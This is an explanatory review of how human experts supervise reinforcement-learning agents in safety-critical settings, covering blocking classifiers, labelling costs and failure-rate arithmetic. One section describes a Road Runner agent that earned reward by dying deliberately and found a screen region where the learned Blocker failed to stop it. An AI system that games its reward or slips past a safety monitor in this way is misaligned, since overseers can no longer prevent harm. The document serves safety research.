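# Expert feedback for training agents in safety-critical settings: what it costs and what risk remains

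## Expert feedback, what it costs, and the risk that remains

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by acting and observing the results. It suits problems where people can recognise success but cannot easily write down how to achieve it. Because the agent learns from its mistakes, it has to make them, which is a problem wherever a mistake can injure someone or wreck equipment. One remedy is to involve an expert, a person who can recognise danger, in the training. The expert may block, correct or score the agent's actions, or demonstrate the task. Papers also call this person an overseer, supervisor, contractor or mentor. Experts have limited time and make mistakes, so anyone who relies on them needs to know how much of their time the training takes and how much risk remains afterwards.

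### Learning to drive by crashing

When a car learns to drive, the learning agent receives a description of its situation at each time step, called the state, which might include its speed, position in the lane and distance to the car ahead. It then picks an action, such as braking or turning the wheel. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing, perhaps with a point for every metre of progress and a large deduction for a collision. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. The agent learns by adjusting π to increase its total reward over the long run.

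A new agent doesn't know which actions earn reward, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it can't yet predict. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. If that probability is 1% and the car makes ten choices a second, it makes a random move every ten seconds on average, whether it is on an empty road or beside a school. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez point out that this kind of exploration ignores risk and can keep causing failures after learning has finished if the randomness is left on.

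A heavier penalty for crashing does not solve this problem. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains why for "model-free" agents, which learn directly from experience which actions lead to reward and build no internal simulator of the world. Such an agent receives the penalty only after it crashes, so until it has crashed or done something similar, it has no experience that distinguishes the fatal action from any other. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the expert considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, whereas driving too slowly is only a poor action.

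Many researchers leave danger out of the reward and score unsafe behaviour with a separate number, here called a safety cost. The agent then maximises expected reward subject to a limit on, for example, the expected total safety cost, so nobody has to decide how many metres of progress a collision is worth. But the agent must still learn which actions carry a safety cost, and a limit on an average can still allow a rare disaster.

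Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez hold that an agent with no outside or prior knowledge of its environment cannot avoid bad outcomes completely. A simulator could supply some of that knowledge, and so could a dynamics model, which is a simulator the agent learns and uses to predict what it will observe after a sequence of actions. Saunders and colleagues doubt that simulation will suffice for the most safety-critical tasks, because these involve people, and nobody can accurately simulate how people change their behaviour in response to a machine. The remaining source is a human expert who can already recognise danger.

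### What an expert can supply

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies human feedback along nine dimensions. These include whether the person evaluates, instructs or describes, and whether they volunteer the feedback or answer a request for it (a query). Six forms of feedback matter most for safety, and they require very different things from the expert.

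In a demonstration, the expert performs the task and the agent learns to imitate it. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as a sample of behaviour that is optimal by the expert's own standards, independent of anything the agent has done. The expert therefore needs skill at the task and an interface good enough to show it, and some robots have more moving parts than a person can control at once. Good demonstrations also contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. A good driver, for example, rarely drifts onto the verge, and so rarely shows how to get back onto the road. DAgger, a well-known imitation learning method, fills this gap by asking the expert for the right action in states that the learner's own policy reaches, as *UniIntervene++* (2026) summarises it.

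A block requires less skill. The expert watches each action the agent proposes and replaces dangerous ones with something safe, such as braking. This works if the danger is visible just before harm occurs and events unfold slowly enough for a person to react. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a case where it doesn't work. A fast car can't brake at the last second as a slow one can, so the expert has to foresee the danger earlier. In a takeover, the expert takes the controls, drives out of danger and hands them back, which requires the reaction speed of a blocker and the skill of a demonstrator. Blocks and takeovers are both interventions.

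An expert gives a corrective action after the agent has acted, by looking at what it did and supplying something better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) separates corrections from interventions by this timing and notes that after a correction, the record contains what the agent did when left alone, whereas after an intervention one can only estimate what would have happened. When an expert intervenes, nobody finds out whether the car would have stopped by itself, so an over-cautious expert gets little evidence of being over-cautious. Corrections do provide that evidence, but on a real road the car may crash before the expert can give one.

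The remaining forms of feedback require only judgement from the expert. Someone who cannot drive can still tell a smooth lane change from a frightening one. The expert either scores one piece of behaviour or picks the better of two, and *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) counts such comparisons as another kind of evaluation. Given enough comparisons, a training algorithm can fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how the expert would score behaviour, and the agent can then practise using the model's scores without the expert. But behaviour has to exist before anyone can judge it, so scores and comparisons prevent catastrophes during training only if the behaviour being judged is simulated, imagined or already safe.

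Metz and colleagues observe that an expert's silence can count as agreement when the expert is free to speak up. With blocking, silence can hardly be read any other way, because the purpose is to collect examples of what the expert lets through. An expert who looks away for a second can therefore add a false negative, an unsafe action marked as safe, to the safety training data.

### From scores to blocks

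The current methods grew out of work that aimed to speed up learning as much as to make it safe. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) starts from the objection that a driving agent should not learn by hitting road barriers. Its framework, TAMER, ignores the environment's reward. Instead, a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's response to action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It does not add up future approval the way an ordinary agent adds up future reward, because an attentive trainer has already weighed the action's long-term effects before pressing the key.

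In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a human trainer to react to each action separately. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key-press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. When no key-press came, the agent learned nothing from that step, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention.

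Nineteen people used TAMER to train Mountain Car agents, and nine used it to train Tetris agents. By their third game, the Tetris agents cleared about 66 lines. The strongest automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands, but they needed thousands of games and learned nothing in the early ones. If every failed game represents a damaged car, TAMER's faster learning is attractive despite its lower final scores. TAMER reduces crashes but does not rule them out, because the agent becomes less likely to repeat an undesired action only after the trainer has seen and punished it.

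In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, objected to treating human feedback as a kind of reward at all. "Right" and "wrong", they argued, are evidence about which action is best, and evidence can be unreliable. Let C be the probability that a label agrees with the best policy, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is right is then

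C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Under the formula, an agent needs many more labels from a less accurate expert. If labels are correct 80% of the time, three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give 98.5% confidence that an action is right. If they are correct 55% of the time, the same confidence takes a surplus of 21. When the action is right, reaching that surplus takes about five labels on average at 80% accuracy and about 210 at 55%. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume errors are independent. An expert who misreads a particular bend will probably misread it every time, and more labels will only make the agent more confident in the mistake.

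Griffith and colleagues tested the idea on tiny versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program acting as the teacher. Their method beat the alternatives in both games when feedback was constant and always correct. When the teacher labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, their method did best in Frogger but worse than two of the three alternatives in Pac-Man.

Abel and colleagues moved the person from the learning algorithm to the connection between agent and world. A small program on that connection can change the states the agent observes, the actions it sends out or the rewards it gets back. The program does not depend on how the agent works inside. They illustrate blocking with a grid that contains pits of lava. When the agent tries to step into a pit, the program blocks the action and the agent stays where it is. It receives a penalty at least as bad as the 200-point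 penalty for falling in, so it can learn to avoid the pit without entering it.

They also proved how much error such a scheme can tolerate. Suppose the expert can estimate the long-run value of every action to within β. The best action can then appear at most 2β worse than another, because the expert may underestimate the best by β and overestimate the other by β. An expert who blocks only the actions that appear more than 2β worse than the top-rated one will therefore never block the best. By the same reasoning, any action the expert allows is at most 4β worse than the best. In the lava grid, where a sensible move is worth about 200 points more than a fatal one, this guarantee rules out fatal moves only if the expert's estimates are accurate to within about 50 points.

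No human took part in these experiments either. A program blocked a game-playing agent whenever it was about to break a speed limit. After 400,000 actions, an agent trained without blocking performed almost as well, but its total return over the whole period was around five times worse. Abel and colleagues left people out because a human would have had an enormous amount of work and might have slowed training unacceptably.

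### The components of feedback cost

Expert feedback takes time and attention, which the number of labels or interventions measures poorly. A supervisor who stops a car ten times in an afternoon has spent most of that afternoon watching the road between stops. Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time required by multiplying the time per observation by the number of observations, which came to about four hours for the simple video game Pong. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, add that constant vigilance is expensive and causes fatigue and slow reactions. They have a reason to stress this because they are arguing for a system that removes the person, but anyone who has worked a night shift would find the point hard to dispute.

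An expert who only answers queries can do other work between them, but each query requires the expert to drop that work, figure out what the agent is facing, answer, and then pick the work up again. Queried feedback may also be worse. In an experiment with people working beside a robot, *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that volunteered feedback was scarcer than prompted feedback, but more informative and apparently more sensitive to safety violations. One explanation it offers is that people answer a prompt based on what has just happened, so their answer may not reflect that the robot came too close a minute earlier.

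Each correction or demonstration takes more time and effort than a judgment, partly because some attempts fail. In the user study of *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025), participants needed on average at least five failed attempts to produce ten successful demonstrations, and many blamed the joystick. The method under test took less than half as much human time as its competitor, but participants reported the same workload for both. Time evidently doesn't capture effort, so studies that report only time leave out part of the burden of giving feedback.

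*Q-OIL* (2026) directly compared interventions with demonstrations. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots supervised a simulated arm on three tasks and stepped in when it was failing or making too little progress. Relative to the length of an optimal run, intervening was less efficient than demonstrating for every participant. Judged against a reference for optimal behaviour, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases. These interventions were meant to help the arm make progress, and people may well be more reliable at preventing a collision than at improving a grasp. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an expert's actions are always correct.

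### Where the remaining risk comes from

Residual risk is the probability or rate of unsafe events that persists despite the feedback. It has five main sources.

- The expert can err, by missing a danger, reacting too late or choosing a bad correction.
- A model that imitates the expert can err on its own account, as when a Blocker, a classifier trained on the expert's decisions about which actions to block, lets through an action the expert would have stopped.
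- Under distribution shift the agent meets situations unlike those on which the expert gave feedback, either because the world has changed or because the agent's own learning has taken it somewhere new.
- A simulator or dynamics model can be wrong about the real world, so that a policy that was safe in simulation fails on the road.
- The feedback may not express what the expert wants: *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) argues that interventions alone do not fully specify a task, and indeed a car that never leaves its parking space will never need one.

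Definitions of "safe" also differ in the period they cover. Saunders and colleagues use the word for an agent that never takes a catastrophic action during training, while the definition in Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez covers training, deployment or both. This matters because a method can do well in one period by moving the risk into the other. An expert who watches every action and never errs keeps training free of catastrophes, but once the expert stops supervising, the risk depends on the Blocker or the learned policy. Training a driving agent in a simulator harms nobody, but leaves all the danger to when the agent starts driving on real roads.

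### Counting rare failures

Small risks per action add up faster than intuition suggests. If an agent fails with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, it gets through one step safely with probability 1 − p and through T steps with probability (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If the chance of failure per step, p, is 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure over T = 100,000 steps is about 63%. An agent that makes ten decisions a second takes that many steps in under three hours. To keep the chance of any failure in that time to 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 1 in 10 million. A classifier that is right 99.9% of the time is far too inaccurate to meet that rate if even a small fraction of the agent's proposed actions are dangerous.

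The same arithmetic limits testing. If an agent completes n independent episodes without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with that record at the usual 95% confidence level is the p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, meaning that a clean record would have had only a 5% chance. For large n, p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 1,000 clean episodes rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% per episode. An agent that failed at that rate would have a 95% chance of at least one failure in its next 1,000 episodes. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean episodes, which is easy in a video game but nearly impossible on a physical robot with a person standing next to it.

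Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, and the bound from testing applies to later use only if later use resembles the tests. Successive steps of one drive share the same weather and traffic, so whole episodes are closer to independent trials than single steps are. Even so, if 1,000 test drives are near-identical repetitions of 20 routes, the effective number of trials is closer to 20, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 14%. An agent that keeps learning during the test is slightly different in every episode, so the clean record of its earlier versions does not automatically carry over to later ones. Tests done only on dry roads put no limit on how often the car fails in the rain.

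## Blocking catastrophic actions in Atari games

Saunders and colleagues tried to keep the safety of constant expert supervision while greatly reducing the time the expert spends watching. In Human Intervention Reinforcement Learning (HIRL), a person supervises the agent for a few hours, then a Blocker trained on that person's decisions permanently replaces them. The researchers tested HIRL on three Atari games, where mistakes do no real harm. They defined certain outcomes as catastrophic and asked whether an agent could learn to play well without ever causing one.

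### From the expert to the Blocker

At each step, the expert looks at the state s and the agent's proposed action a. If the action is catastrophic, the expert replaces it with a safe action a*, and the agent receives a penalty r* instead of the reward that a* would have earned. The program stores every pair (s, a) with a label for whether the expert blocked the action.

Two members of the team acted as the expert. This phase lasted about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. Inspecting an action before it happens is easy in a game but much harder on a robot. Because showing someone a robot's action without carrying it out is difficult and slow, *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, instead assumes that people step in based on what they predict the robot will do.

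The Blocker is a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image classifier. It takes the screen image and the proposed action and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the action resembles those the expert blocked. The Blocker stops any action whose score exceeds a threshold. A high threshold lets some catastrophic actions through, while a low one stops many harmless actions too, perhaps so many that the agent can't learn the game. Because a needless block wastes a move and a missed block causes a catastrophe, Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn.

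Experimenters can check a Blocker's threshold only against catastrophic actions that the expert has already seen, and there were only 120 of those in Pong. Even if a Blocker caught 120 out of 120 fresh examples, that would rule out only miss rates above about 2.5%, by the 3/n rule for tests with no failures. The examples used to set a threshold aren't fresh, so they provide weaker evidence.

The Blocker also has to replace whatever it blocks. In Pong it replaced each blocked action with moving the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's move but removed the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again until it picked an action the Blocker allowed. To make sure the agent always had an option, the Blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous. This rule works if at least one action is safe, but if every action leads to death, it lets one of them through.

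For this reason among others, the experiments covered only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the agent can avert by changing course just before they happen. For example, a Pong paddle at the edge of a forbidden strip can still move away. Losing a point in Pong is often not locally avoidable, because the decisive error happens hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent that, an expert would have to be good enough at Pong to recognise a losing position early. The expert in HIRL only had to see what was about to happen, which took no skill at the game. Driving involves both kinds of catastrophe, and Saunders and colleagues expect their method to help more with the locally avoidable ones.

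### Results in three games

In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the ordinary game but made a simple rule for a first test. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level, which happens mainly when the Coyote catches the player's character.

Saunders and colleagues compared HIRL with two alternatives. One agent trained without oversight. The other, a penalty-only agent, began training with an expert who blocked its catastrophic actions. Afterwards, it received a penalty for such actions, but nothing blocked them.

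Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With HIRL, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, HIRL cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames. The penalty-only agent caused far fewer catastrophes than the unsupervised one, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the games.

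The HIRL agents improved faster than the penalty-only agents and reached higher scores, even though blocking could have made the games harder to learn. For example, an agent's paddle might move up when the agent pressed "down".

The Blocker allowed no catastrophes in Pong, but it had few chances to fail. After mastering the game, the agent proposed a catastrophic action only about once in 100,000 frames, or about 100 times in 10 million frames. Saunders and colleagues therefore tested the same Blocker on agents with different designs, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip, and it stopped every catastrophe. For a rule this simple, a few hours of labels from one agent's play were enough to protect other agents, so researchers can collect the labels once and then try several learning methods.

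### Why penalties alone did not work

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty-only agent lost more reward for causing a catastrophe than it could earn in a whole episode, so it should have learned to avoid catastrophes after causing a few. In Space Invaders, the software reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which made such a large penalty impossible and the comparison less fair.

Saunders and colleagues attribute its persistence to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. "Catastrophic" here refers to the loss of knowledge, not to danger. Once an agent has learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it no longer receives penalties for going there. But each update still changes the network that encodes this avoidance, and no new data corrects the drift. Eventually the agent goes there again, receives the penalty and relearns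 to avoid it.

There was a second possible explanation. The Pong agent chose its actions at random, using probabilities set by its policy, so it could have picked a bad action now and then without having forgotten anything. To separate the two causes, Saunders and colleagues switched off learning and randomness independently and counted how often the agent attempted a catastrophe. The Blocker was in place throughout, so the attempts did no harm. These were the average numbers of attempts per episode:

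| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses at random from its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness while learning continued made the agent attempt catastrophic actions more than six times as often. One possible reason is that an agent that always takes its top-rated action will repeat a forgotten mistake at every opportunity, whereas a random one will sometimes do something else. Switching off learning reduced the attempts in both rows. The drop in the top row is only a little over twice its standard error, so chance could account for part of it, but the drop from 0.079 to zero is much harder to attribute to chance. Saunders and colleagues also tracked the probability that the policy assigned to a catastrophic action, which kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten even after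 the agent had mastered Pong.

The Blocker does not have this problem because its training has finished, so nothing overwrites what it learned. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that the cycle of forgetting and relearning continues as long as training does. He also said that an agent that has learned not to propose blocked actions should then be safe to deploy. The Pong results support this only for an agent that has stopped learning and no longer acts at random, since the frozen agent that still chose at random attempted a catastrophe about once every 330 episodes. An agent that keeps learning after deployment still needs the Blocker.

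### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

Road Runner is harder than Pong because it rewards the catastrophe. Earlier agents had learned to die at the right moment, which sends the player back to repeat part of the first level. An agent can earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master, so it learns to die deliberately. A perfect Blocker would prevent this.

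With the first version of the Blocker, deaths were rare until the agent had trained for 16 million frames. The agent then learned to run along the top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the Coyote, which killed it. The Blocker did not block this, presumably because the top of the screen looks different from the places where the expert had blocked actions. Deaths rose to an average of 0.002 per frame, not far from the 0.005 of an agent with no oversight.

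The agent got past the Blocker through random exploration, without needing to be told that a Blocker existed. It eventually died in a way that the Blocker missed, the death earned points, and the learning algorithm made the same behaviour more likely. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that make a classifier fail.

A Blocker's accuracy on stored data is therefore a poor predictor of how many catastrophes it will allow later. A test on stored data weights each mistake by how often the situation occurred in that data. If early agents visited the top right corner once in a million frames, misjudging it would hardly affect the test score. An agent that is rewarded for dying there will go back whenever it can, and the same mistake will then account for most of its deaths. Pong offered no reward for entering the forbidden strip, so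 an ordinary Pong agent had no reason to look for situations the Blocker misjudged.

Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker, then retrained it. The death rate fell twentyfold, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Much of the failure therefore seems to have come from labellers' mistakes, and correcting them helped far more than spending those 20 minutes watching more of the game would have. But the corrections added no new situations, so the new Blocker could still miss a way of dying that was absent from those 20,000 frames. The team also diagnosed the problem by watching recordings of an agent that had already died thousands of times, whereas the developers of a real car would have to find the faulty labels before the first crash.

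### What the labels cost

The expert's time, C, is the time per observation, t_human, multiplied by the number of observations, N_all. Saunders and colleagues break this down further. The Blocker needs to learn from some minimum number of catastrophic actions, N_cat, and the expert has to sit through many safe ones while waiting for them. If ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, then N_all = ρ × N_cat, and so

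C = t_human × ρ × N_cat.

In Pong, the expert took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the Blocker learned from 120 catastrophic examples. That makes 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, of expert time.

The ratio ρ was only 166 because the agent was a beginner and kept trying to enter the forbidden strip at the bottom of the screen. After 200,000 frames it had learned to stay away, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the expert had started with an agent that already behaved that well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 111 days of watching around the clock, or 333 eight-hour shifts.

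The safer the agent, the more time an expert must spend to produce each useful label, because the agent gives the expert very little to block. This is a problem because engineers would sensibly prefer to start with an agent that already avoids most dangers. Such an agent still needs a Blocker, since it might fail in its new surroundings.

A small version of the problem occurred in Space Invaders. The agent starts each game on the left of the screen, and after a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. It never went under the other two barriers, so the expert could not label any shots at them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that gathering those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right. Choosing the starting state is easy in a game, but not in a real setting such as a car in the middle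 of a skid.

Even so, HIRL saved a lot of labour where it worked. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Saunders and colleagues report that they labelled about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders in four hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At the same labelling rate, 5 million frames would take 500 hours. The lower figure makes sense if the expert only has to judge every fourth frame, since the agent chose an action only that often. By either estimate, the Blocker replaced more than 95% of the human supervision.

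The savings in human labour depend on the dangers appearing early. All three games contain their catastrophes from the start, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that waiting for the agent to reach Road Runner's second level would have increased the labour by orders of magnitude. They also consider Montezuma's Revenge, which has many rooms and ledges to fall from. Agents at the time might have needed 100 million frames to visit every room with a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimate that overseeing this would take a human a year or more. At Pong's 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take about two and a half years without a break. The formula also excludes the time the team spent checking labels afterwards for Space Invaders and Road Runner.

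### Ways to reduce the labour

Changing any factor in the formula could reduce the human time required. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples would lower N_cat, and Saunders and colleagues suggest that experts could help by explaining why an action was dangerous as well as blocking it. An explanation takes longer than a block, so this saves time only if N_cat falls by a larger factor than t_human rises. The saving may also be limited when catastrophes are varied. A Blocker can learn "too near the bottom" from 120 examples, but there are many ways to meet the Coyote in Road Runner, and a Blocker may need examples of most of them.

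To lower ρ, the agent could deliberately seek out catastrophes early in training while the expert blocks each attempt. If the expert misses a fixed share of dangerous actions, collecting 120 examples will let through the same number of catastrophes on average, whether it takes four hours or four months. But the expert may miss a larger share if emergencies come so quickly that there is less time for each, or so rarely that the expert stops paying attention. Collecting the examples in a simulator avoids this problem, provided the simulated dangers look enough like the real ones.

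Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that using agents that learn faster could either increase or reduce the expert's total time. The expert would have fewer frames to watch before the agent had met every kind of danger, but the agent would also learn sooner to avoid the dangers it had met, which raises ρ.

The expert could also stop supervising while the agent is in familiar situations and return when a new one arises. In the 2020 interview, Saunders named this as one of the techniques he would ideally want, because some situations arise only late in training and handing over completely to a Blocker may be impossible in many domains. This requires a way to recognise new situations that never misses a dangerous one. The top right corner in Road Runner was such a situation, and nobody called the expert back. More recently, *UniIntervene++* lets a learned agent decide when to intervene on a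 physical robot but keeps a human takeover as a backstop.

### Looking ahead with a dynamics model

The most ambitious remedy is to give the agent a dynamics model, so that it can predict a catastrophe without first causing one. Saunders and colleagues compare this to chemists avoiding certain substances that no human has ever been exposed to. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) is an early attempt to combine model-based agents with human intervention.

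*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) addresses the catastrophes that HIRL did not cover. Its method, MBHI, first released in 2021, trains a group of classifiers to imitate the expert's blocking decisions. Before the agent acts, MBHI uses a dynamics model to predict the trajectory that would follow, and the classifiers check it for catastrophes. If they find one anywhere along the trajectory, MBHI blocks the agent's next action, even if that action looks harmless by itself.

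A car going too fast for the next bend may need several coordinated actions to avoid a catastrophe, so HIRL's fixed replacements may not be enough. MBHI instead chooses substitutes with model predictive control, a planning method that tries out sequences of actions in the model, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again at the next step.

On several safety tasks, Xu and colleagues found that MBHI caused fewer catastrophes than the baselines and needed less experience to learn. Reducing catastrophes is an advance, but HIRL's original aim was to avoid them entirely.

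MBHI looks ahead, but it still needs labels because its classifiers learn from an expert's blocking decisions, as HIRL's Blocker does. So when catastrophes are rare, each useful label still takes a lot of expert time.

How far ahead the model can predict also limits which non-local catastrophes the agent can avoid. A few steps may be enough for a car that must brake a moment early, but not for a Pong player whose mistake came hundreds of frames before the lost point. Predicting further ahead is hard because each predicted step builds on the last, so the model's errors accumulate.

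Even short-term planning depends on the accuracy of the model. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, prove that an agent can avoid unsafe states by planning a short time ahead, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the model is sufficiently accurate. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that when the model is imperfect, an action it predicts to be safe can still break a safety rule in reality. Their method is more cautious where the model is uncertain.

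*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how much risk can remain even with perfect labels. Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on two Atari games, Assault and Seaquest, for 40 million frames each. Experts wrote the safety rules in advance and a program applied them to every state, so fatigue and carelessness could not cause labelling errors. Before each action, the agent simulated 512 possible futures. Learned estimates of later danger extended this check to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play. If fewer than 99% of those futures looked safe, a backup policy trained only to avoid danger took over.

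This look-ahead reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest. Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent only once, so chance may have affected the size of the reductions. Thousands of violations remained in both games. One likely reason is that the agent had to learn its dynamics model and backup policy from scratch, with no expert to block its actions while both were poor. In HIRL, a human blocks catastrophic actions during this early period.

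*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) fills the same gap with a cautious policy, trained beforehand on recorded data or in a simulator. The agent starts with this policy and can fall back on it while learning a model of the real environment. No expert has to watch the early training, but someone must first make sure that the cautious policy is safe in the real world. A dynamics model can also reduce the expert's work by generating imagined trajectories for the expert to judge before the agent tries anything dangerous.

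## Judging imagined behaviour instead of real trials

An expert who blocks actions live, as in HIRL, has nothing to label until the agent attempts something dangerous. ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation) avoids this wait by generating dangerous behaviour inside a dynamics model and showing the expert a video of it. A reward model learns from the expert's scores, and the agent stays out of the real environment until the expert is satisfied with the reward model. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and tested it with programs standing in for the expert. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) then tested it in a 3D game with feedback from people.

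### Choosing what to show the expert

ReQueST learns its dynamics model from recorded trajectories. Reddy and colleagues recorded agents acting at random, which could be dangerous. They argue that one dynamics model can serve many tasks, so the unsafe events happen once rather than once per task. They also suggest replacing the random trajectories with safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

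An optimiser then searches the dynamics model for trajectories that would be useful to label. There are four kinds, which DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* illustrates with clips from a driving game called Car Racing:

- Trajectories with the highest predicted reward show the car driving down the road and making a turn. If the expert thinks one of them is bad, the reward model contains a mistake that an agent would exploit.
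- Trajectories with the lowest predicted reward show the car leaving the road as fast as it can. They supply examples of danger.
- Trajectories on which several copies of the reward model disagree show the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down. Labels for these help with borderline cases.
- Trajectories unlike any that the expert has already labelled show the car standing still, because it was moving in most of the earlier data.

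For each kind, the optimiser looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how well τ fits the purpose (for example, how low its predicted reward is) and p(τ) is the probability that the dynamics model gives it. A small λ allows bizarre trajectories, while a large one keeps them realistic. In Car Racing the most realistic setting worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that people may struggle to label unrealistic driving.

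Omitting the lowest-reward trajectories hurt performance in Car Racing more than omitting any other kind. Unlike HIRL, ReQueST can produce dangerous examples on demand, no matter how safe the agent has become.

The main safety test used a simpler task, in which an agent moves around a square towards a goal and must avoid a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in testing. Agents trained on real trajectories rarely came across the trap in training, and they failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

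This result is less impressive than it sounds, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics model for this task by hand and let the optimiser place the imagined agent anywhere in the square, including inside the trap. They call the set-up a sanity check. The result shows that labelling imagined danger can protect a real agent if the simulator can depict that danger, but it doesn't show that anyone can learn such a simulator from safe data.

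### Collecting apples near a cliff

Rahtz and colleagues took up that harder problem. Their agent sees a 3D arena from a first-person view, as a small colour image, and has about 15 seconds to eat three apples by walking up to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. In the cliff-edge version, the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off. Each version comes in three sizes, and the danger is closer in the smaller arenas.

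The training had five steps:

1. Twenty contractors explored the arena. Their instructions were to visit as many places as possible and view them from many angles, without falling off. Eating apples was optional.
2. A dynamics model learned from these recordings to predict what the agent would see after a sequence of actions.
3. The dynamics model generated 500 clips of random behaviour. A contractor scored them, and a first reward model learned from the scores.
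4. An optimiser adjusted the imagined actions to make the predicted reward as high or as low as possible. A contractor scored 100 clips of each kind, and the reward model learned from these too.
5. The agent entered the real arena and used both models to plan.

The contractors gave their scores as reward sketches, which Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) developed for real robots in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. A reward sketch is a curve that a person draws with the mouse while moving back and forth through a video, and its height shows how well the agent is doing at each moment. In the apple task, the curve was at zero when no apple was in view and rose towards its maximum as the agent approached one. The contractor had to drop the curve straight to its minimum as soon as the agent got close to the edge. One sketch of a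 50-frame clip therefore gives up to 50 scores, while a simple verdict would give one.

The agent planned by model predictive control, the method that MBHI used to choose substitute actions. It simulated 128 random sequences of 100 actions, added up the predicted reward for each, carried out the first 50 actions of the best sequence and then planned again. Those 50 actions took just under a second, during which the agent did not replan. Planning for a 15-second episode took about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines sharing the work. A game can pause while the agent plans, but a car or a robot would need planning to be at least 60 times faster.

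### Who fell off the cliff

For comparison, Rahtz and colleagues trained an ordinary agent by trial and error in the real arena, with one point for each apple and a one-point penalty for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but it fell more than 900 times first, even in the best case. Raising the penalty to 5 or 10 points stopped the training from converging.

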